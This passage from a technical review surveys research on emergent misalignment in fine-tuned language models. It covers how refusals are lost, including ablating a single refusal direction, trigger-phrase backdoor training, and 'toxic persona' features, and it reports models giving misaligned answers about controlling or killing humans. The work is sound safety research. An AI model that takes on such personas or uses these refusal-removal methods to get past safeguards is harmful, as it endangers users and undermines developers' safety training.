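*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports a different pattern over five rounds with Llama 3.1, though its unsafety scores measure something closer to ordinary harmful behaviour than to emergent misalignment. When the researchers used one dataset for both harmful and safety training, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, both kinds of training gradually had less effect, and the model settled between the safe and unsafe extremes. With another safety dataset, the unsafety score fell from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first safety round, but later rounds left it at about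 0.77 whichever data came last. General performance also declined modestly. Repeated retraining may therefore make a model harder to change in either direction, and developers can't count on safety data to work as well in later rounds as in the first.

### How a gradual change can look sudden

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers count misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues' test, for instance, counts only answers scoring below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores at each checkpoint follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, and that the average falls by 10 points from one checkpoint to the next:

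| Average score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 90 | Less than 0.01% |
| 80 | 0.04% |
| 70 | 0.4% |
| 60 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 30 | 50% |

The average score declines steadily, but the misalignment rate barely changes for the first half of the run and then rises sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein avoid this problem by comparing average scores, but their significance test introduces another cut-off.

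Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a change look sudden. Nghiem and colleagues found that under full fine-tuning, the shift in activations they were tracking had levelled off by update 10, their first checkpoint after the start, so their data can't show whether it was gradual or abrupt before then. Schreiber and Goldstein say they saved a checkpoint every five updates, but most of the safe checkpoints they list are multiples of four, so the exact spacing of the points on their curves is uncertain.

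Noise from a small set of test questions can also produce a false jump or hide a real one. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment with all 320 of their questions about harmful behaviour, but only 0.44 with 24 of them.

Averaging over seeds can do the opposite and make a sudden change look gradual. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was update 24 on one seed and update 12 on the other. If each run had jumped straight to its final level soon afterwards, the average would have risen in two smaller steps, and with ten seeds it might have looked like a smooth slope. Researchers should therefore plot each run separately to see whether the change is abrupt.

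Researchers still need more seeds to tell a real effect from chance. Across the 23 final comparisons in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, a 5% significance cut-off would produce about one false positive on average even if insecure code had no effect. In one run of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure-code model scored significantly better than its control. Six of the seven misaligned runs remained significant after Schreiber and Goldstein corrected for the number of comparisons.

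## Measurements of what changes inside the model

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that an ordinary alignment test misses, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with an early-stopped Qwen model. Measuring a model's activations might reveal such a change before it appears in ordinary answers, and show whether a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can still recognise them. Both uses require knowing which internal changes affect behaviour, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it does.

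### Ways to compare activations

Researchers give the model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and record the activations at each layer. The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, averaged over prompts. High values can be misleading, because even at a cosine similarity of 0.96, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 29% as long as the part parallel to it.

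Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the prompts are arranged relative to one another. Let $H$ hold one layer's activations, with a row for each prompt and the average row subtracted. The matrix $K = HH^\top$ then contains the dot product of every pair of prompts. With $K_b$ from the model before fine-tuning and $K_s$ from the model after it,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(K_b K_s)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K_b^2)\,\text{tr}(K_s^2)}}$$

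A score of 1 means the arrangement is the same apart from overall size. Rotating all the activations together doesn't affect the score, which is useful for comparing two unrelated networks. Within one model, this insensitivity to rotation can hide a serious change, because later layers respond to particular directions.

Effective rank measures how many directions the activations spread over. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of $H$ and $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$, it is

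$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

Two equally important directions give an effective rank of 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.4. Two models can have the same effective rank but use entirely different directions.

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a property of the prompt, such as whether the request is harmful. If a probe trained on the original model fails on the fine-tuned one, the information may have moved to another direction, so researchers should train a new probe before concluding that the information is gone. The logit lens, which needs no training, passes an intermediate activation through the model's output layer to show which tokens score highest.

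A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into many features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. Comparing features can reveal changes that the other measures miss. Suppose a harmful prompt produces the activation (10, 1.5, 0.5), a harmless one produces (10, 0.5, 1.5), and fine-tuning swaps the last two numbers for every prompt. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 0.99 for both prompts, because the large first number dominates. CKA is 1, because swapping two axes doesn't change how the prompts are arranged relative to each other. Suppose also that an SAE subtracts the constant part, (10, 0, 0), and has one feature for each of the other two numbers, active only when that number exceeds 1. Fine-tuning switches the harmful prompt from activating only the first feature to activating only the second, so the cosine similarity between its old and new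 features is 0.

### Where the changes are largest

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the published base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The activations differed most in the final layers. In OLMo2-32B, CKA similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit through most of the model, but by more than 12 near the end. Some of that increase may occur because activations in the last fifth of these models are much larger even before fine-tuning. CKA and cosine similarity don't depend on the overall size of the activations.

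Effective rank was nearly the same at each depth in both versions of the model. It plateaued in the middle layers and collapsed in the last fifth. Fine-tuning therefore changed the activations but had little effect on how many directions they spanned at each depth.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) also found the lowest CKA in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Li and colleagues trained every weight of four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Changes in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, had no such pattern and varied with the model and the task. Attention changed much more in Llama-3.2-1B than in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger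 model's richer features, but they also trained the larger model for fewer epochs.

The weights tend to change most in late layers too. Harada and colleagues found this across the 1,070 models they fine-tuned, but weight change correlated most strongly with accuracy gain about 60% of the way through the model. From that depth onwards, the activations varied along more independent directions than they had before fine-tuning.

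In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the important layers before fine-tuning. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar each layer's activations were to those of its neighbours, and called the least similar layers "change points". In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the activations shifted most between layers 8 and 14 and hardly at all after layer 15. They then fine-tuned the model, restored small groups of layers to their original weights, and measured how much the loss rose.

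Restoring the old change-point layers did the most damage. The rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the resulting loss was about −0.84 to −0.88 on five datasets. The correlation was weaker for Phi-3-mini (−0.53 to −0.80) and close to zero for the base version of LLaMA-2-7B. The base and chat versions have the same architecture, so the pattern must depend partly on earlier training.

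The studies thus point to the last layers, the layers at 60% depth, and layers 8 to 14 of 32. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Zhao and colleagues measured the size of a change, Harada and colleagues measured its relation to accuracy, and Liu and colleagues measured the effect of undoing it.

### Features that change while cosine similarity stays high

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared raw activations with SAE features in Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer instruct model. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks and passed their activations through SAEs that Google had trained on the original model. Three copies trained on 2,000 examples each, while the fourth, which learned to call software tools, trained on only 50. The table gives the final cosine similarities, using the largest of three SAEs.

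| Training data | Raw activations, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusals (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

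In the refusal run, about four-fifths of the drop in feature similarity at layer 22 happened within the first 400 examples.

Chopra concludes that stable activations can hide a large change in meaning, but the gap between the two measures probably overstates that change. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before it computes its features, and the raw comparison does not. In the three-number example, subtracting the constant part lowers the cosine similarity from 0.99 to 0.6 before the threshold applies. A fairer comparison would first subtract the average activation from both sets. Chopra also had no control that randomly disturbed the activations by the same amount, so it isn't clear how much any disturbance of that size would lower feature similarity. Because the SAE learned from the original model, it may also describe the fine-tuned activations poorly.

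Chopra also claims that safety training acts unusually early in the model. To test where features changed, Chopra found the main directions in which activations had shifted and moved the original activations along each one. Chopra flagged directions that switched unusually many features on or off as outliers, and kept the ten most affected features for each outlier. The refusal data produced 30 such features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The other tasks produced at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7.

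This is weak evidence of a special profile for safety. Each direction contributes ten features, so the ratio of 30 to 10 means only that three directions passed the cut-off at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By cosine similarity, the features changed far more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as they did for every other task. A judge model classed only 2 of the 30 features at layer 7 as related to safety. Gemma had also already been through instruction training, so the experiment measured the effect of additional refusal data, which may differ from the effect of the original safety training.

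In the same analysis, some of the features that changed seem irrelevant to the task. Features related to computer code made up 5 of the 20 affected features at layer 22 after training on mathematics, and 4 of 10 after training on logical inference. These counts are small. Descriptions of SAE features are often imprecise, so a "code" feature may also respond to the structured text in those datasets.

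### Large changes and important changes

Activations in late layers can change a lot even if fine-tuning doesn't change the weights there, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. A change in an early layer carries forward and may grow. A low CKA at the last layer therefore doesn't show that the change began there. Harada and colleagues' correlation also doesn't show that changes in the middle layers cause the gain, because those layers may change alongside whatever does cause it.

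Li and colleagues compared change with a direct estimate of importance. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's output would change if one connection between two components carried information from a corrupted prompt. For a connection into component $v$, the score is

$$S = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{a_v} L \cdot \Delta a_v\big]\,\right|$$

In this formula, $L$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an activation, and $\Delta a_v$ is the change in that activation caused by corrupting the prompt to remove the key information. For sentiment classification, for example, Li and colleagues masked the words that expressed the sentiment.

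Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and tested them by actually substituting the corrupted information. On a question-answering dataset, this cut Llama-2-7B's performance by 84%, compared with 52% for 400 random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. They describe the relation between change and importance as weak but give no correlation coefficient.

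Their method finds what the finished model relies on, which may differ from what fine-tuning changed to improve it. For example, a component could be essential both before and after training yet hardly change. The result is good evidence that a large change isn't a reliable sign that a component is important, but it doesn't show that the large changes in late layers were unnecessary.

Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal blocks of layers and trained LoRA matrices in only some of them, with about the same number of trainable weights in each case. Training one middle block of OLMo2-7B gave 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 28% for LoRA in every layer. Training only the last block of OLMo2-1B gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for LoRA in every layer. For the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, the best middle blocks beat ordinary LoRA by only 3 points. A model can evidently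 learn a task well through its middle layers, which ordinary fine-tuning changes relatively little. But a model trained only in its middle layers may learn a different solution from one trained in every layer.

Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models, which tests ordinary fine-tuning more directly. On MMLU, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to show which layers matter.

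Liu and colleagues' interventions had clearer effects. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses 35.0% of the time. Freezing the five layers with the largest shifts between neighbouring layers reduced this to 9.0%, while freezing the five with the smallest shifts reduced it to 17.7%. Both versions froze five layers, so the difference is evidence that the choice of layers matters for this kind of harmful training.

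Removing the strongest direction from the same model's activations at layer 12 mainly changed the format of its answers to multiple-choice questions, and 87% of the answers kept their meaning. Removing the top three directions changed how the model reasoned about the options. A measure dominated by the strongest direction could therefore show a large change when fine-tuning has altered little besides the format of the answers.

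### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In 2024, Jain and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning leaves intact most of what a model learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues report that Jain's team applied pruning and probes to models trained on synthetic tasks, and argued that fine-tuning adds a lightweight "wrapper" around existing abilities. If so, an ability that seems to have disappeared may only be hidden. Deleting a few weights or training briefly could bring it back, whereas an erased ability would need to be learned again.

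Later work supports part of this view. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues in which fine-tuning strengthened a model's existing mechanism for tracking objects in a text. They also cite *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), which found that training on mathematics mostly rearranged the connections between components. Huang and colleagues found that models kept traces of safety training after it was reversed, which is also consistent with this view, though it concerns something learned in fine-tuning.

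Li and colleagues' own experiments suggest that fine-tuning does more than add a wrapper around existing components. Fine-tuning on one task usually made their models worse at very different tasks, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more components. When they froze the shared components of Llama-3.2-1B while training it on question answering, it later scored 46% higher on translation than after ordinary fine-tuning. Across nine such tests in two models, the improvement ranged from 2% to 84%. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had altered components the other task needed. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested freezing an equal number of unshared components, because training fewer weights may reduce the damage regardless of which weights are frozen.

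The wrapper idea may therefore describe short or gentle fine-tuning reasonably well but heavier training poorly. In Guo and colleagues' largest full fine-tuning run, Llama lost general knowledge, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning only adds a thin layer over intact abilities.

### The refusal direction

Refusals seem to depend on a particularly simple mechanism. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Call the resulting direction $r$, scaled to length 1. To remove it from an activation $h$, they computed

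$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that removing one direction from chat models' internal activations made them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. This is causal evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning weakens refusal through the same direction.

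Researchers could test that by measuring $h \cdot r$ on harmful prompts before and after benign fine-tuning. If $h \cdot r$ falls along with the refusal rate, the model is no longer producing the signal. If $h \cdot r$ stays the same while the refusals disappear, the signal is still there but later layers no longer respond to it.

### Safety routing

Guo and colleagues argue that a model gains its knowledge of harmful content in pretraining, and that safety training then trains the late layers to use that knowledge to produce refusals. On this view, benign fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in place but disrupts the late layers' use of it.

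Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, calculated from gradients on 100 refusals. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples multiplied the matrix's largest eigenvalue by 11.2 in one part of the final layer. In a model trained to answer science questions, a similar measurement on those questions rose only by a factor of 1.2.

The rise is partly a by-product of the lost refusals. When a model stops refusing, its predictions are further from a refusal target, so its gradients on refusals grow. But this alone doesn't explain why the same measure kept falling in the middle layers, so the concentration of the rise in the final layers may still be informative.

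Guo and colleagues then used the logit lens on harmful prompts. At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the highest logit among a set of compliance tokens, $C$, from the highest among a set of refusal tokens, $R$:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_{\ell,t} - \max_{t \in C} z_{\ell,t}$$

Before benign fine-tuning, the refusal logit rose above the compliance logit near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and ended higher.

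To test causation, they copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one at the position of the first response token. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original margin, which they take as evidence that the final layer causes the loss of refusals. But only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that layer, so the copied activation would produce nearly the original logits wherever the damage had occurred. A better test would be to restore the original weights of the late layers and keep the fine-tuned weights in the earlier ones.

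Easy recovery is also not conclusive evidence that safety training survives benign fine-tuning. A refusal prefix works even on a base model, so its success after fine-tuning doesn't show that anything from safety training remains. Retraining provides better evidence, since fifty safety examples restored refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 benign ones. But a model that refused everything would also have a harmful-response rate of zero, so this result shows recovery only if the repaired model still answers harmless requests.

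None of these tests directly measures whether the model still recognises harm. Refusal tokens could gain probability for other reasons, such as an apologetic style that also appears on harmless prompts. *DataShield* reports a separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which is more direct evidence, but the separation could reflect differences in subject matter. A stricter test would pair harmful and harmless requests on the same subject, such as how to make a poison and how to treat poisoning, and train new probes on both versions of the model.

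Most of the evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests comes from fairly light fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues ran their logit-lens and patching tests on the model trained on 100 benign examples. After training on 5,000, the same model had lost much of its general knowledge and may also have become worse at recognising harmful requests.

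## Tests of why narrow training spreads

The loss of refusals can explain why a fine-tuned model answers harmful requests, but not why training on insecure code changes its answers to questions about ruling the world. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the cause of this spread contested and notes that differences in training setups make it hard to test the explanations against one another. One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a bad character the model learned in pretraining. Others are that it weakens the effects of earlier safety training, that the training data and unrelated questions share directions inside the model, or that the formatting tokens found in every chat carry the new behaviour from one subject to another.

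### Persona features

Pretraining text includes the words of many kinds of people, so a model may learn features that represent their characters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that training on bad answers strengthens the features for malicious or sarcastic characters, because these features make the bad answers more probable and so lower the training loss. Such characters behave badly on many subjects in the pretraining text, so a model with these features strengthened also behaves badly on many subjects.

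To find the features, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning in four steps:

1. They measured the average activation of each feature on 44 questions that can draw out misaligned answers.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had risen across nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
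3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They also used these 10 to steer misaligned models in the opposite direction.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the 10 most strongly, to work out what it represents.

Adding a feature's direction to the activations strengthens the feature, and subtracting it weakens the feature.

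The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

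The toxic persona feature might also serve as an early warning. Its rise during fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The early change that Wang and colleagues saw with only 5% bad answers was a rise in this feature. They had chosen the feature because it rose in misaligned models, though, so the perfect separation is partly a result of that choice. A developer would also need to know how often the feature rises in models that never become misaligned.

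A harder test is to look for warning signs without knowing what misbehaviour to expect. When Wang and colleagues ranked features by their activations on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, though someone would then have to decide which of the 100 mattered. Other researchers track character traits without an SAE. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which one team found that a model's shift along a trait's "persona vector" during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much the model showed that trait. The team proposed using these vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

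### A replication on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models. They compared each model trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. They then read descriptions of the features that changed most and picked about 30 per model with themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery.

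| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The steering rates come from settings where at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The fine-tuning rates have no such limit, and about 18% of answers were incoherent for Llama and Qwen.

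As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same pool of strongly changed ones. The average best misalignment rate was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the hand-picked features. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning also didn't predict its effect when they steered with it. Most of the features that fine-tuning strengthens therefore have little to do with misalignment.

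Weakening the features gave less consistent results. Doing so for one Gemma 2 feature, linked to megalomaniacal declarations, cut misalignment to about 1% in all three fields. But weakening the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't reliably remove it, so a feature can be enough to cause misalignment even if fine-tuning didn't act through it. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed also reduced misalignment. For example, boosting one linked to the assistant's role cut Llama's misalignment rate after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

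### Tracing the features to web text

If these features come from pretraining, particular kinds of text should activate them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the harmful features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. The search can't show that the models learned the features from these documents, because the models' pretraining data is not public.

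Fine-tuning on the 1,000 top documents for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But it didn't make the models coherently misaligned, even after GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter from the documents and another model wrote a matching prompt for each document. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 had a misalignment rate of 10.4%, and 9.6% of its answers were incoherent. The same procedure with random documents produced a misalignment rate of 4.0%, so the villainous content contributed to the effect.

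These results count against the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which only strengthening the feature matters. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has to attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a web page about a villain may not do. They can't tell whether the synthetic pairs worked because they were in question-and-answer form or because a model had written them. Zhang and colleagues' chemistry experiment suggests that the form matters more, because its models became misaligned from forum answers that people had written in reply to questions. General damage may explain part of that effect, though.

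### Removing a persona during training

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct needs a set of persona directions to become misaligned, which steering a finished model doesn't show. Nadaf removed the directions throughout fine-tuning.

To find the directions, Nadaf had the unmodified model read each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The answer was the same both times, so any difference in the activations over its tokens came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four fields, including code. The sets of directions from different fields had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

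| Change to the model or its training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model, highest dose | 45.4% |

Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, with its score for learning this task falling from 0.90 to zero. A model can't generalize from a task it hasn't learned, so the result doesn't show that the spread depends on a separate mechanism. However, the task score was based on alignment scores, so anything that made answers more aligned would have lowered it.

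When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by just 36%. The finished model may have had other ways of producing bad answers, or removal may be less effective at that point. In separate runs, Nadaf let the model's activations use the persona directions but blocked weight updates along them. Misalignment barely changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%), so the model could evidently become misaligned through other changes to its weights.

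A model that became broadly misaligned while these directions were absent would be strong evidence against the persona explanation. Nadaf found no such case, but tested only one model.

### Erosion of earlier alignment

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the model's earlier alignment training and lets the base model's behaviour return, rather than creating misalignment. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model and the instruct model after fine-tuning on insecure code.

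The base and misaligned models both gave fairly high probability to a harmful answer about killing dangerous humans, while the instruct model gave it much less. After the words "I wish I could", the instruct model concentrated its probability on words such as "help" and "provide". The other two spread theirs more widely, over words that included "control" and "erase". But a misaligned model should give misaligned text a higher probability whatever caused the misalignment. A better test would check whether the fine-tuned model had also moved towards the base model on harmless text to which the base and instruct models assign different probabilities.

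Giordani also defined an "alignment direction" at each layer by subtracting the base model's average activation on insecure code from the instruct model's. Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the instruct model in early layers and moved towards the base model in later ones. But the direction includes everything instruction training changed, such as style. The study also has no model trained on secure code for comparison, so the same drift might appear after any training on code.

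The third piece of evidence is a comparison of the gradients from insecure code with those from the same code when the user asks for it for educational purposes. After subtracting an average, Giordani found that gradients from the two datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. But subtracting a shared average can produce this result by itself. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

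Nadaf made a similar comparison without subtracting an average. For 75 groups of test prompts, Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would favour misaligned answers over aligned ones. In 69% of the groups, the step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the step on educational code did, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect. After adjusting for step size, Nadaf found that a step on harmless chat data favoured misaligned answers even more strongly. After 375 steps, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, and those trained on insecure code did so 1.8–5.2% of the time. The user's apparent intent therefore made a small difference to the first step, but in this model it didn't lead to the difference in behaviour that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

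If misalignment were a return to the base model, the fine-tuned model and the base model should misbehave on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' harmlessness scores question by question and found an average correlation of only about 0.3 on their two larger question sets, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The comparison is imperfect because a base model doesn't follow instructions well, so the researchers had to rewrite the questions as text for it to complete.

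The erosion explanation also predicts that models with more safety training will deteriorate more, and that a model with none won't deteriorate. Ji and colleagues did find that models with more positive training deteriorated more, but the later training directly opposed what those models had learned. When Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, the helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so the loss of refusal training can't be the main cause there.

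This objection does not rule out a weaker form of the erosion hypothesis. The helpful-only model had still been through instruction training, and it may have lost the good conduct it learned there. Vetter and colleagues found that narrow training suppressed features linked to empathy and to the assistant's identity as well as to refusal, and that restoring one such feature could reduce misalignment. The weaker form would be wrong if a base model with no assistant training became just as misaligned from narrow training. Betley and colleagues' base-model experiment suggests that this happens, but their test questions were too similar to the training data for the result to be conclusive.

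### Overlap between training and test prompts

In Zhang and colleagues' explanation, fine-tuning changes how a model responds to its training prompts, and the change may reach any other prompt that the model represents similarly. To test this, they measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations on training prompts, then tried to rebuild the shift on each test question from the main directions of the training shift.

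With 128 directions, the rebuilt shift at the last token of the prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the actual shift. In a 5,120-dimensional space, 128 random directions would give about 0.16. The shift on unrelated questions was therefore largely the same as the shift on the training prompts.

They also checked whether questions that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning shifted more similarly afterwards. The table shows how much of the variation in similarity the overlap explained, both with the training prompts' directions and with random directions in their place.

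| Layer and tokens | Training-prompt directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 32 of 64, last token | 84% | 3% |
| Layer 32, average over the prompt | 25% | 9% |
| Layer 64, last token | 26% | 4% |
| Layer 64, average over the prompt | 18% | 1% |

The relation is strong only in the model's middle layers, at the last token of the prompt. The model predicts the first word of its answer from that token, so the change could plausibly matter there.

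This evidence is mostly correlational. Adding the average shift in activations on training prompts to the original model's activations on test questions brought them closer to the fine-tuned model's at layer 32, but this doesn't show that the answers became harmful. Zhang and colleagues also looked at one layer at a time and used only LoRA. They didn't include harmless training data in this experiment, and any fine-tuning might shift activations on training and test prompts together.

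A direct test would keep the bad answers the same and vary how much the training prompts overlap with the test questions. If misalignment didn't change with the overlap, the explanation would fail. The explanation also has to account for Betley and colleagues' educational control, in which a small change to the request almost eliminated the spread.

### Superposition

A model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so strengthening one feature can also strengthen others. Suppose the direction for careless code has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction for malicious speech. Moving an activation 10 units along the first direction also moves it 3 units along the second, even if the training data contain no malicious speech.

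Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use this geometry to explain emergent misalignment. In Vetter and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning data are more likely to cause misalignment when their SAE features lie close to toxic ones. If so, a developer could measure the distance before training and remove the riskiest examples. Minegishi and colleagues tried this.

Vetter and colleagues chose the web documents that most strongly activated harmful features, yet training on them didn't produce coherent misalignment. This result counts somewhat against this explanation, but closeness to toxic features may raise the risk only when the data are also written as an assistant's answers. The evidence against the explanation would be stronger if a set of assistant-style answers close to toxic features caused no more misalignment than a distant set that the model learned equally well.

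### Shared weights

Several results suggest that different kinds of narrow training change the same parts of a model. Nadaf compared three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random changes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked each model's attention heads and found that three of the top five were the same in every misaligned model. The paper treats whether those heads affect behaviour as a separate question.

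Orgad, Wei and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested shared weights by removing them. They gave each weight $W$ a score based on a set of target answers:

$$I = W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

$L$ is the loss on those answers. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1. The weight therefore helps produce the target answers. Orgad and colleagues set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, but kept those that also mattered for harmless tasks.

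They first applied this to harmful requests. Removing about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even when they supplied the opening of a harmful answer or disabled refusal. Removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Training on 30 harmful examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

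This led to the idea that emergent misalignment might release the same harmful ability. Zhang and colleagues attribute that view to an earlier version of the paper, whose title described the mechanism as "unified". The revised version tests the idea by removing the harmful-answer weights before narrow training, which should prevent the spread if harmful answers and emergent misalignment depend on the same weights. This removal reduced misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than removing weights chosen for emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues now treat the two as distinct.

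To find the weights for emergent misalignment, researchers used bad answers from a model already trained on one narrow field. They removed those weights from the original model and then trained it on bad advice. The removal reduced misalignment outside the field in all three models and all three fields they tried, while removing random weights of similar size did not. In most cases, removing weights chosen from one field also reduced the spread of misalignment from another.

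The models still learned to give bad advice in the training field about as well as before. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn a narrow bad behaviour without the broad one. It appears to conflict with Nadaf's result, where both disappeared together. But Orgad and colleagues scored the bad advice directly, while Nadaf inferred it from alignment scores. Removing a few weights may also disrupt a model less than removing whole directions at every step. The separation was imperfect, since one version of Qwen2.5-14B became significantly worse at coding.

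### The piggyback hypothesis

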